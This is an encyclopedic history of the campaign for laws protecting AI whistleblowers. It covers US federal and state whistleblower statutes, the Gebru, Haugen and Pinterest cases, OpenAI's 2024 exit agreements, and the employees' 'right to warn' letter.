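# History of the push for laws to protect AI whistleblowers

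## What whistleblower law covered before the AI campaign

A whistleblower is a person inside an organization who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Since 2024, legislators, employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and lawyers who represent whistleblowers have sought laws to protect people who report dangers from AI systems. They have worried most about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because employees may learn that a model is dangerous before anyone outside does. California enacted such a law in 2025, and Congress was still considering a bill in August 2026.

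The Continental Congress passed a resolution on whistleblowing in 1778, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). Today the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal statutes, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Most of these statutes cover one industry or one kind of lawbreaking. A company that released a dangerous AI model in early 2024 might have broken no law, and the AI campaign grew out of that gap.

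### The parts of a whistleblower law

Most American employees work at will, so their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract, statute or court decision forbids it. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, though one may cover their industry or the subject of their report. Whistleblower laws make an exception to at-will employment by forbidding retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or other punishment for making a report. They usually also give the worker somewhere to file a complaint.

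Whistleblower statutes protect a report only if it comes from a covered worker, concerns a subject the statute lists, and goes to a recipient the statute allows. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, describes how the statutes also differ in the way workers can enforce their rights. The time limit for a claim may be 30 days or three years. Some statutes offer a jury trial, and others only an administrative hearing. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation but gives intelligence officers no way to seek relief.

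Suppose that in early 2024 an engineer at a privately held frontier AI developer in San Francisco learns that the company will release a new model after cutting its safety testing short. The completed tests suggest that a determined user could get the model to plan damaging cyberattacks. No law requires the tests, and the company has made no false statement about them. The engineer confidentially sends her findings to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

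In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) described a very similar hypothetical case and doubted that the employee would have any legal recourse. In their version the company also misrepresents its test results in public, which a creative prosecutor might be able to use. Without that misrepresentation, the engineer here has a weaker case.

### Federal statutes for private employers

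Congress has passed whistleblower protections industry by industry. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin lists nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. LawAI adds railroads and food processing. The technology industry has no whistleblower statute of its own. The House ombuds office suggests that tech employees may be able to use more general laws, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which forbids employers to punish workers for complaining to OSHA. But that act concerns hazards at work, not the danger to people outside the workplace that worries the engineer.

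Railroad workers have broader protection because federal law covers them when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions" (quoted by Bullock and Arnold), even if nobody has broken a rule. Congress had therefore already accepted the principle that the AI campaign would ask for and applied it to some private employees, but never to software.

The most relevant general statute is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its current text, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to companies with publicly traded securities and to their subsidiaries and contractors. It protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders.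 The protection covers reports to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or other person at the company with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

In early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so the act did not cover most of their staff. It did cover Google DeepMind's staff, because DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, a listed company. The engineer would still gain little by moving there, because a badly tested release is not in itself a fraud on shareholders. Her case would be much stronger if the company had told investors that the testing was complete.

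Dodd-Frank, the financial reform act of 2010, added an award program that pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties when their original information leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million. Bullock and Arnold put the total at over $2.2 billion, paid to more than 444 people since 2012. The act also lets workers sue employers who punish them for reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, with relief that includes reinstatement and double back pay. Luskin points out that AI employees could use these provisions if a listed or SEC-registered company broke securities law when marketing its technology or soliciting investors. The provisions would not help the engineer, who has no securities violation to report.

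Rule 21F-17, an SEC regulation under Dodd-Frank, forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. It expressly forbids doing so by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The rule applies to every "person", so it covers private companies as well as publicly traded ones. According to the National Law Review, a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by writing the rule so broadly.

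The SEC has enforced the rule. From the program's start in 2011 to November 2024, it brought 32 enforcement actions over efforts to impede reports and five over retaliation, according to GAO. Eleven of the 32 came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year, and the largest penalty was $18 million. The SEC can fine an employer and seek a court order about its future conduct, but it cannot reverse a firing.

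The rule bars the engineer's employer from using a contract to stop her from telling the SEC about securities fraud, but it does not cover a contract that stops her from telling another agency about a dangerous model. She might report an AI product to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, but the FTC has no statutory power to protect its informants from retaliation, and OSHA has no authority to take up retaliation complaints over reports to the FTC.

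### How a retaliation claim works

Workers who do qualify for protection under a statute often follow a procedure that Congress wrote for airlines in 2000. The aviation act itself covers only employees of US air carriers, aircraft and component manufacturers, and their contractors, according to the FAA, the federal aviation regulator. But Sarbanes-Oxley adopts the act's procedure by reference, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 federal bill, follows the same general pattern, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The steps below come from section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, in OSHA's text of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*.

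1. The worker files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 90 days of the punishment. In practice OSHA receives it. The Secretary notifies the employer of the allegations and the evidence.
2. The worker makes an initial showing that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, which means that it played some part in the decision. If she cannot, the Secretary dismisses the complaint without an investigation.
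3. The employer can stop the investigation at this point by demonstrating, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.
4. Otherwise the Secretary investigates, hears the employer's side, and has 60 days from the complaint to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. If there is, the Secretary issues a preliminary order for reinstatement, back pay and compensation.
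5. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing. An objection does not suspend reinstatement, so the worker can be back at her desk while the employer contests the case. If nobody requests a hearing, the order becomes final and no court may review it.
6. After a hearing, the Secretary may find a violation only if the worker has demonstrated that the report was a contributing factor, and the employer still has the defense described in step 3. The final order is due within 120 days of the end of the hearing. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals.

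The employer carries the heavier burden of proof. Suppose an airline mechanic reports a safety violation in March, misses two deadlines in April and is fired in May. Under an ordinary test of causation, he would have to show that he would still have his job if he hadn't made the report, and the missed deadlines would make that hard. Under this standard, he only has to show that the report contributed to his firing. The airline must then prove that it would have fired him for the missed deadlines alone. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. In February 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same burdens, does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

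Sarbanes-Oxley favors workers more than the aviation model does. A worker has 180 days to file a complaint. If the Secretary of Labor has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the filing, the worker can take the case to federal district court and ask for a jury trial.

Most successful complaints end in a settlement. According to GAO, across all the statutes that OSHA enforces, 868 cases settled in fiscal year 2023, and OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that an employer had retaliated in another 23. GAO lists both groups as positive outcomes for the worker and leaves out failed complaints, so these figures don't show how often complaints succeed.

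The engineer cannot use this procedure because no statute protects her report. The burden of proof applies to the dispute over why an employer acted, which arises only when the report is protected. If hers were, she would probably do well, since the company fired her over the report and might not even deny it.

### California, New York and the common law

Most frontier model developers are headquartered in California, and LawAI regards section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their employees. The section covers public and private employees in every industry. They may report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company, and employers may not adopt policies to prevent such reports. This protection is far wider than that of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it covers only reports of legal violations.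 LawAI concludes that it would not apply to an employee who warned the government that a model could help users make biological weapons, unless the company's conduct broke some law.

How much a law of this type protects depends on how much regulation exists to be violated. The aviation act also protects reports of violations, but an airline mechanic can cite many federal standards, and most things that could bring down an aircraft will breach one of them. An AI engineer in 2024 had almost no comparable standards to cite. Bullock and Arnold use the file-sharing service Napster as an earlier example of the law lagging behind technology. Napster started in 1999, and the courts took until 2005 to settle the legality of the services that copied it with slightly different technology.

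New York had gone further than California. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes either violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The same engineer, working in the company's New York office, would therefore have had a plausible claim. She would first have had to make a good-faith effort to raise the matter with her employer, unless an exception applied, such as an imminent and serious danger to the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) singles out New York among otherwise patchy state laws. A similar test took effect in Illinois only in January 2025.

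Where no statute helps, a dismissed worker can turn to judge-made common law. Courts in many states forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and whistleblowing that serves public safety often qualifies. LawAI objects that protection depends heavily on the state and the facts, so a worker can rarely know in advance whether she is covered, even with a lawyer. The engineer might win on this ground, but she could find out only after losing her job.

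### The wider protection for federal employees

Congress had long ago passed a law that protects reports like the engineer's when they come from federal civil servants. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most employees of the executive branch, along with applicants and former employees, but excludes the FBI and the intelligence agencies. It protects reports of violations of law, serious mismanagement or waste, abuses of official power, and any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger involves no breach of law.

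The phrase "substantial and specific danger" has a fairly settled meaning. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these cases, looks at how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how bad it would be. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first two bear on whether the danger is specific, and the third on whether it is substantial. The employee's belief must be one that a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach, and a mere policy disagreement does not count. Civil servants are unusually free to choose whom they tell, and may even go to the press unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order keeps the information secret. A former chief of the US Park Police did so when she spoke to the *Washington Post*.

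If the engineer worked at a federal agency that was about to deploy the same model in a public service, the legal test would cover her. Her test results, the launch date and her plausible account of serious damage would make her warning look strong on likelihood, timing and severity. A colleague's warning that AI systems in general may one day escape human control would probably fail on likelihood and timing. The test therefore leaves out a good part of what worries people in the AI industry.

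A separate statute extends the test beyond civil servants to employees of federal contractors and grantees, protecting those who report a substantial and specific danger or a violation of law related to a federal contract. An engineer whose company sold services to the government might have tried to rely on it. It is uncertain how far the statute would cover concerns about a commercial release unconnected with the government's contract, and it would not have protected staff at a developer with no federal contract or grant.

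### Contracts that keep employees quiet

Retaliation law deals with what an employer does after an employee makes a report, but a contract can stop her from making one. The most common such contract is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids an employee to share confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticize the company, even on the basis of public facts.

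NDAs have a legitimate purpose. As LawAI notes, a law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a company collect its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. Congress tried to balance secrecy and disclosure in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney. The immunity applies only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer suspects no violation, so if her report contains trade secrets, the company could sue her as well as fire her.

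Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a whistleblower, but an NDA can deter people from reporting even if it never reaches a court. GAO interviewed specialists from six organizations that work on disclosures, and most of them said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage reports. Employees may not know that a broad clause is unenforceable, and asking a lawyer costs money. GAO offers the specialists' testimony but no count of the reports that NDAs deterred, and such a count may be impossible to make.

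The contracts get their force from how AI companies pay staff. Part of that pay is equity, a stake in the company that an employee earns in stages, commonly over four years. She normally forfeits any unearned, or unvested, equity when she leaves, so dismissal costs her more than a salary even if she has signed nothing unusual. A company can add pressure by threatening to take away the equity she has already earned, known as vested equity, unless she signs a restrictive agreement when she leaves. OpenAI did this before its exit agreements became public in May 2024.

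Under forced arbitration, an employee agrees, as a condition of being hired, to take any later dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. She gives up a jury, and outsiders seldom learn what happened. Sarbanes-Oxley voids such agreements for claims under its own provisions and bars any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving the rights it grants. State laws often have weaker wording. Some forbid any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents whistleblowing, but LawAI doubts that this wording covers an NDA that an employee signed individually.

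### Main dates, 2019 to 2026

Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank each followed a financial disaster, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that legislators should act before an AI disaster occurs. Pressure on the technology industry was already building in February 2024, when The Signals Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024) credited employees with the biggest revelations about large technology companies over the previous decade. Three months later, news about OpenAI's exit agreements turned attention to AI.

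| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 23, 2019 | The European Union adopts its directive on the protection of whistleblowers. |
| October 5, 2021 | Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testifies to the US Senate about the company's internal research. |
| January 26, 2022 | New York's broader version of Labor Law 740 takes effect. |
| May 2024 | The press reveals OpenAI's exit agreements. |
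| June 4, 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter calling for a "right to warn". |
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. |
| May 15, 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. |
| May 22, 2025 | The House passes a budget bill that would bar states from regulating AI. |
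| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove that bar from the budget bill. |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier models. |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| June 2026 | Senators Grassley and Chris Coons propose nearly identical protections to Grassley's bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill. |

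## The first demands from technology workers and scholars, 2018 to 2023

In 2018, researchers and employees who wanted protection for technology whistleblowers mostly looked to companies to provide it. That December, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published ten recommendations in *Let's begin with better regulation, protecting workers, and applying "truth in advertising" rules to AI* (2018). In one of them, it urged technology companies to protect ethical whistleblowers and let employees refuse work they objected to. The institute wanted governments to regulate AI in other ways, but it left whistleblowing to company policy. Earlier that year, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others had listed two open research questions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018): how well whistleblower protections had worked in other fields, and whether they could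 help prevent the misuse of AI.

Company policy soon looked like a weak safeguard at Google. In 2018 some 20,000 employees in 50 cities, by the organizers' count, walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In April 2019 two of the organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, alleged in a letter that Google was punishing them. According to Fortune (2019), Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, wrote that she could stay at Google only if she gave up her work on AI ethics there and at the institute. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout her managers told her they would demote her and halve her staff. If their accounts are right, a voluntary policy would have left both women relying for protection on the company they accused.

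### Katyal's case for insiders

Sonia Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, looked to existing law. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she argued that whistleblowers could expose algorithms that discriminate. Her argument concerned civil rights and did not address catastrophic accidents.

Her starting point was that people harmed by a biased algorithm often can't tell. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU had trouble finding plaintiffs, because a woman who never saw an advertisement couldn't know what she had missed.

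Outside investigators have trouble too. Supreme Court decisions have left little patent protection for this kind of software, and copyright covers only the exact wording of the code, so companies rely on trade secrecy. Courts often accept a company's trade secret claim without examining the code. Researchers who test a website with fake accounts may face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. An employee, by contrast, may already have access to the code and the training data.

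Katyal supported the idea with figures showing that employee tips first exposed nearly 40 percent of fraud cases, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits and 13.4 percent for management reviews. The comparison has limits, because an employee who sees a false invoice usually recognizes the fraud, while bias in an algorithm may be invisible even to the person who wrote it. Katyal conceded that reading source code reveals little about how a system treats people, and that investigators would have to run the code on real data.

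Katyal proposed using the trade-secret immunity of 2016, which Congress adopted through an amendment by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley. She liked that the secret goes only to officials and attorneys, who have a duty to keep it, because this answers much of the companies' objection to disclosure. She also stressed that the immunity covers suspected violations of any law, including the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. She hoped companies would check their algorithms more carefully if they knew an employee could take the code to a lawyer.

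One of her examples was Volkswagen, which had programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The software was proprietary, and the deception lasted for years. Under the 2016 act, an engineer who discovered such a program could take the code to a regulator without liability for revealing a trade secret.

The engineer could still lose her job. Katyal acknowledged that the act gives whistleblowers only immunity, and that it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, academics or watchdog groups. She also thought companies might respond by letting fewer employees see their algorithms. Some employees might also use the law as an excuse to take documents in bulk. In one Sarbanes-Oxley case, a judge warned that whistleblower policy did not entitle disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" of documents.

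The proposal suits discrimination cases much better than AI safety cases. An employee who finds that a hiring model rejects qualified women can cite a law that the company may be breaking, but the engineer in the previous section had no such law to cite.

### Gebru's departure and the appeal to legislators

Two years later, a dispute at Google led AI workers to publicly demand whistleblower protection. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial bias in AI, co-led the company's Ethical AI team until early December 2020. She says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned. Fortune (2020) first reported her claim that Google had dismissed her for questioning its commitment to diversity in an email to colleagues. In a later Fortune (2020) report, she said the firing followed Google's rejection of a paper she had co-written, which questioned an AI technology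 central to its search engine. Both the email and the dispute over the paper could have contributed.

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Timnit Gebru, Google, and institutional discrimination in AI* (2021) reports that Gebru asked for advice on whistleblower protection 48 hours before her dismissal, and notes that American law offers little protection in such circumstances. Sarbanes-Oxley protected Google's staff if they reported fraud on shareholders, but Gebru's paper was about the drawbacks of language models.

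Her supporters first put their demands to Google. An open letter had more than 1,400 signatures within days, and according to MIT Sloan it eventually had almost 2,700 from Google employees and more than 4,300 from others. Her former team wrote separately to the company's leaders, asking Google to reinstate her, remove a vice president from their chain of command and guarantee the integrity of its research.

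On February 19, 2021, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. On March 8, the employee group behind the 2018 walkout asked state and national legislatures to strengthen whistleblower law. The group called the existing protections at technology companies "wholly insufficient", as quoted by Whistleblower Network News (2021). It wanted researchers and other technology workers to be able to "call out harmful technology when they see it".

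That wording was broader than Katyal's proposal, because a technology can be harmful without being illegal. It would have covered Gebru's criticism of language models and the engineer's warning about a dangerous release. But legislators would still have needed to decide what counts as harmful and who may receive the report. The group also asked academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited and to turn down sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers.

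VentureBeat (2021) reported that the letter cited the outlet's December 2020 analysis of the Gebru affair, which drew on Katyal's research. By then Katyal was less hopeful about existing law than she had been in her article. She told the outlet that the protections were "totally insufficient", and worried that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then silence them.

VentureBeat counted the appeal as the second of its kind in two weeks, after one from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. But VentureBeat's own summary of the commission's report describes a policy for agencies critical to national security, which would let people report irresponsible uses of AI. That policy would probably not have helped a researcher at Google, so counting the two appeals together makes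 the movement look broader than it was.

Gebru and her allies also considered remedies besides whistleblower law. She supported unions for AI researchers, and the Alphabet Workers Union, founded in January 2021, gave her dismissal as one of its reasons for forming. Congress did not pass the protections the Google workers asked for.

### Ozoma and the Silenced No More Act

California changed its law on contracts that year, and the change came out of a dispute at Pinterest. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former employee, had signed an NDA but publicly accused the company in 2020 of discriminating against her because of her race and sex.

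State law protected only part of what Ozoma had to say. Section 1001 of California's Code of Civil Procedure already stopped settlements of legal claims from concealing facts about sexual assault, sexual harassment, or workplace discrimination based on sex, but it did not cover racial discrimination. A Black woman could therefore speak about sex discrimination by her employer, but might break her agreement if she also described racial discrimination. According to The Verge Today, Ozoma began working to expand the section after she went public. She helped draft the Silenced No More Act, or SB 331, which Senator Connie Leyva introduced. The California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates sponsored it.

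The bill passed the Assembly by 58 votes to 13 and the Senate by 30 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB331* (2021). Governor Newsom signed it on October 7, 2021, and it took effect the following January. It made two main changes:

- Settlements of legal claims could no longer conceal the facts about workplace harassment or discrimination of any kind, including racial discrimination. A claimant could still ask for a term that hid her own identity.
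- Separation agreements could no longer use non-disparagement clauses to stop departing employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Akin Gump, a law firm, notes that similar limits apply to agreements that an employee signs in exchange for a raise, a bonus or continued employment.

The second change addressed a problem similar to the one OpenAI's exit agreements would raise in 2024, but it did not cover reports about AI safety. Suppose the engineer resigns instead of losing her job, and signs a separation agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause. Under SB 331, she can still say that a manager harassed her because of her race, but the clause can stop her from criticizing the company for cutting its safety tests short. This is because no law required those tests, and because the danger falls mainly on people outside her workplace, while the act concerns what happens inside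 it.

The act won support among AI researchers. In December 2021 Gebru praised Ozoma's work in an opinion article and argued that the protection should apply everywhere.

### Haugen's route through securities law

Two days before Newsom signed SB 331, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to the Senate about the company. She had left in May 2021 and given internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. She accused Facebook of putting profit ahead of safety. She also said the algorithms that choose what users see fueled hate and misinformation, and urged Congress to examine them.

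No federal whistleblower statute directly covered those harms. Haugen's lawyer, John Tye of the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, said in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that he advised her to file complaints with the SEC to gain the protections of Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley. Haugen hesitated at first because she didn't want to be adversarial toward the company, but she eventually filed eight complaints alleging that Facebook had misled its investors.

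In effect, she presented evidence of harm to the public as evidence of harm to shareholders. This worked because Facebook had public shareholders and had made statements to them that she could contradict. An employee of a private AI developer with similar worries would have had a much weaker basis for this argument.

Even for Haugen the protection was incomplete. Federal law guaranteed her right to speak to the SEC and Congress, and her confidentiality agreement with Facebook acknowledged that right, but her disclosures to the *Journal* had less protection. PBS noted that Facebook's head of global safety had promised not to retaliate against anyone for speaking to Congress, but that promise did not rule out a lawsuit over the documents she gave to the press. It was also unclear how far the statutes protected former employees. Tye expected the courts to extend the protections to them, but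 he based this on rulings about other laws.

As of October 9, 2021, Facebook had taken no legal action against Haugen, but Tye still feared that even a frivolous lawsuit could be devastating. Whistleblower Aid had by then spent well over $250,000 on lawyers, security, travel and redacting documents. Haugen could not have paid for this herself, and few employees could count on such help.

The clearest whistleblower proposal from that period was H.R. 5485, a House bill to strengthen protections for people who report to the SEC. Its sponsors introduced it the week Haugen testified, according to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Reform Law Would Strengthen Protections for SEC Whistleblowers* (2021). The timing helped publicize the bill but does not show that Haugen inspired it, since sponsors rarely draft such a bill in a few days. The bill dealt only with securities law and was never enacted.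 Haugen herself mostly asked Congress to regulate social media.

### How much carried over to 2024

Katyal's article is the easiest of these efforts to trace into the later campaign. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, cites her ahead of the recommendations in its drafting guide for legislators, the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). Advocates of AI whistleblower laws also share her main premise, that employees know things about AI systems that outsiders cannot easily discover. But a citation is modest evidence of influence, and Katyal herself pointed out that legislators had already relied on this premise in securities and environmental law.

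Senator Grassley connects the two periods more directly. He co-wrote the trade-secret amendment on which Katyal built her proposal, and in 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. He was interested in whistleblowers before her article appeared, though, and there is no evidence that it prompted his bill.

The 2024 campaign began with a different group, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who feared the dangers of advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) compares them with Haugen and Gebru. In each case, it argues, a company hired idealistic people to build safeguards and then lost interest in their work, and some of them spoke out. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the OpenAI employees took their demands from the earlier cases. Later accounts tend to start with OpenAI. The whistleblower section of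 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state, refers to the 2024 open letter, and Sayidali and colleagues open their argument to Congress with one of the letter's signatories. AIWI credits the OpenAI case with influencing Grassley's bill and California's SB 53. It also tells Haugen's story alongside advice on finding a lawyer, so her case still serves at least as an example for AI employees.

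The earlier efforts probably contributed least to the drafting, since the AI Whistleblower Protection Act drew mainly on the older federal statutes described in the previous section. SB 331 was a California precedent for overriding restrictive exit agreements, but Sarbanes-Oxley was an older one. There is no documented link between the text of SB 331 and the later AI bills.

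## OpenAI's exit agreements and the demand for a right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the progress of AI for OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He explained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems generally smarter than humans. On May 11 he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he risked losing equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He told other users that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would say.

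The following week Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike also resigned. They had together led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." Outsiders speculated about a secret project or a purge, and former employees did not correct them. On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) gave a reason for their silence in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

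### What departing employees had to sign

Piper had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. It forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the NDA existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

The secrecy term helped the practice last because people who signed could not warn their colleagues. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by AIWI, claimed that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That is probably too strong, since Vox found another former employee who had declined the first agreement he received. But Kokotajlo was the one who made his refusal public.

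Companies often pay severance in return for a promise not to criticize them. OpenAI's agreement offered only equity the employee had already earned. A contract usually binds people only if they get something of value in return, so the agreement may have been legally weak. Beth Barnes, a former employee who signed it, later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable, according to a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who became Kokotajlo's lawyer, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages. In his view, an employer cannot withhold them to make a departing worker sign a new agreement.

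Few employees had time to get such advice. In a second report, on May 22, Vox described two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and learned that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

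After one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which people who own part of a private company can sell their holdings. Staff depended on these sales because OpenAI was not publicly traded. He would keep his equity but might never be able to sell it.

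OpenAI based these threats on the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity. Under those documents, former employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also decide who took part in tender offers, and could reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. This last power would have made retaliation much more costly to an employee, who could lose past pay along with her job.

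### What the executives said they knew

OpenAI told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The claim that OpenAI had never canceled vested equity may have been literally true even for Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April and whose 60 days had probably not run out. But most of the former employees gave in to the threat, according to Vox.

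On May 18 Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized on X for the clause about canceling equity. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox obtained made both statements harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023. Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested he did know, and AIWI goes further and says Vox had reported that he was aware of the clauses. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read every clause. Kwon's statement is harder to believe than Altman's, because he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in one plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without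 Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI announced broader changes on May 22 and wrote to former employees the next day. The table combines the company's statements to Vox with an account by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Means of pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause in the exit agreement | Dropped the clause from its standard papers and released former employees, unless the clause was mutual |
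| Loss of vested equity for refusing to sign | Promised not to cancel vested equity |
| Loss of vested equity after dismissal for "cause", including a breach of confidentiality | Retracted the clause, according to Hilton |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't "expect that to change" |

OpenAI's reply on tender offers was the least reassuring. The company did not promise to include everyone, and even at an equal price it could let some people sell less than others. According to a CNBC report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

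It is also unclear how many people OpenAI released from their promises. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Its emails varied in wording, and it told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves the agreement in place. Barnes noted that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so she did not know what legal force an email had.

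OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from his non-disparagement clause, but he thought he was still forbidden to reveal that the clause had existed. He therefore asked for permission before announcing his release, and OpenAI gave it. AIWI counts only five people who have publicly confirmed a release, against an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Schlatter's experience suggests that this count may leave out people who were free to speak but didn't know it.

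Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, after public discussion of those terms, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI reports no threat to vested equity at Anthropic.

### Thirteen signatories and a lawyer

After the first Vox article, Lessig, who had also represented Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo his services for free. Kokotajlo recommended him to others who felt the same way. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organized an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the group published on June 4, 2024.

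Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, who had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which fits the group's claim that staff feared retaliation, though 13 people are a very small sample of the industry.

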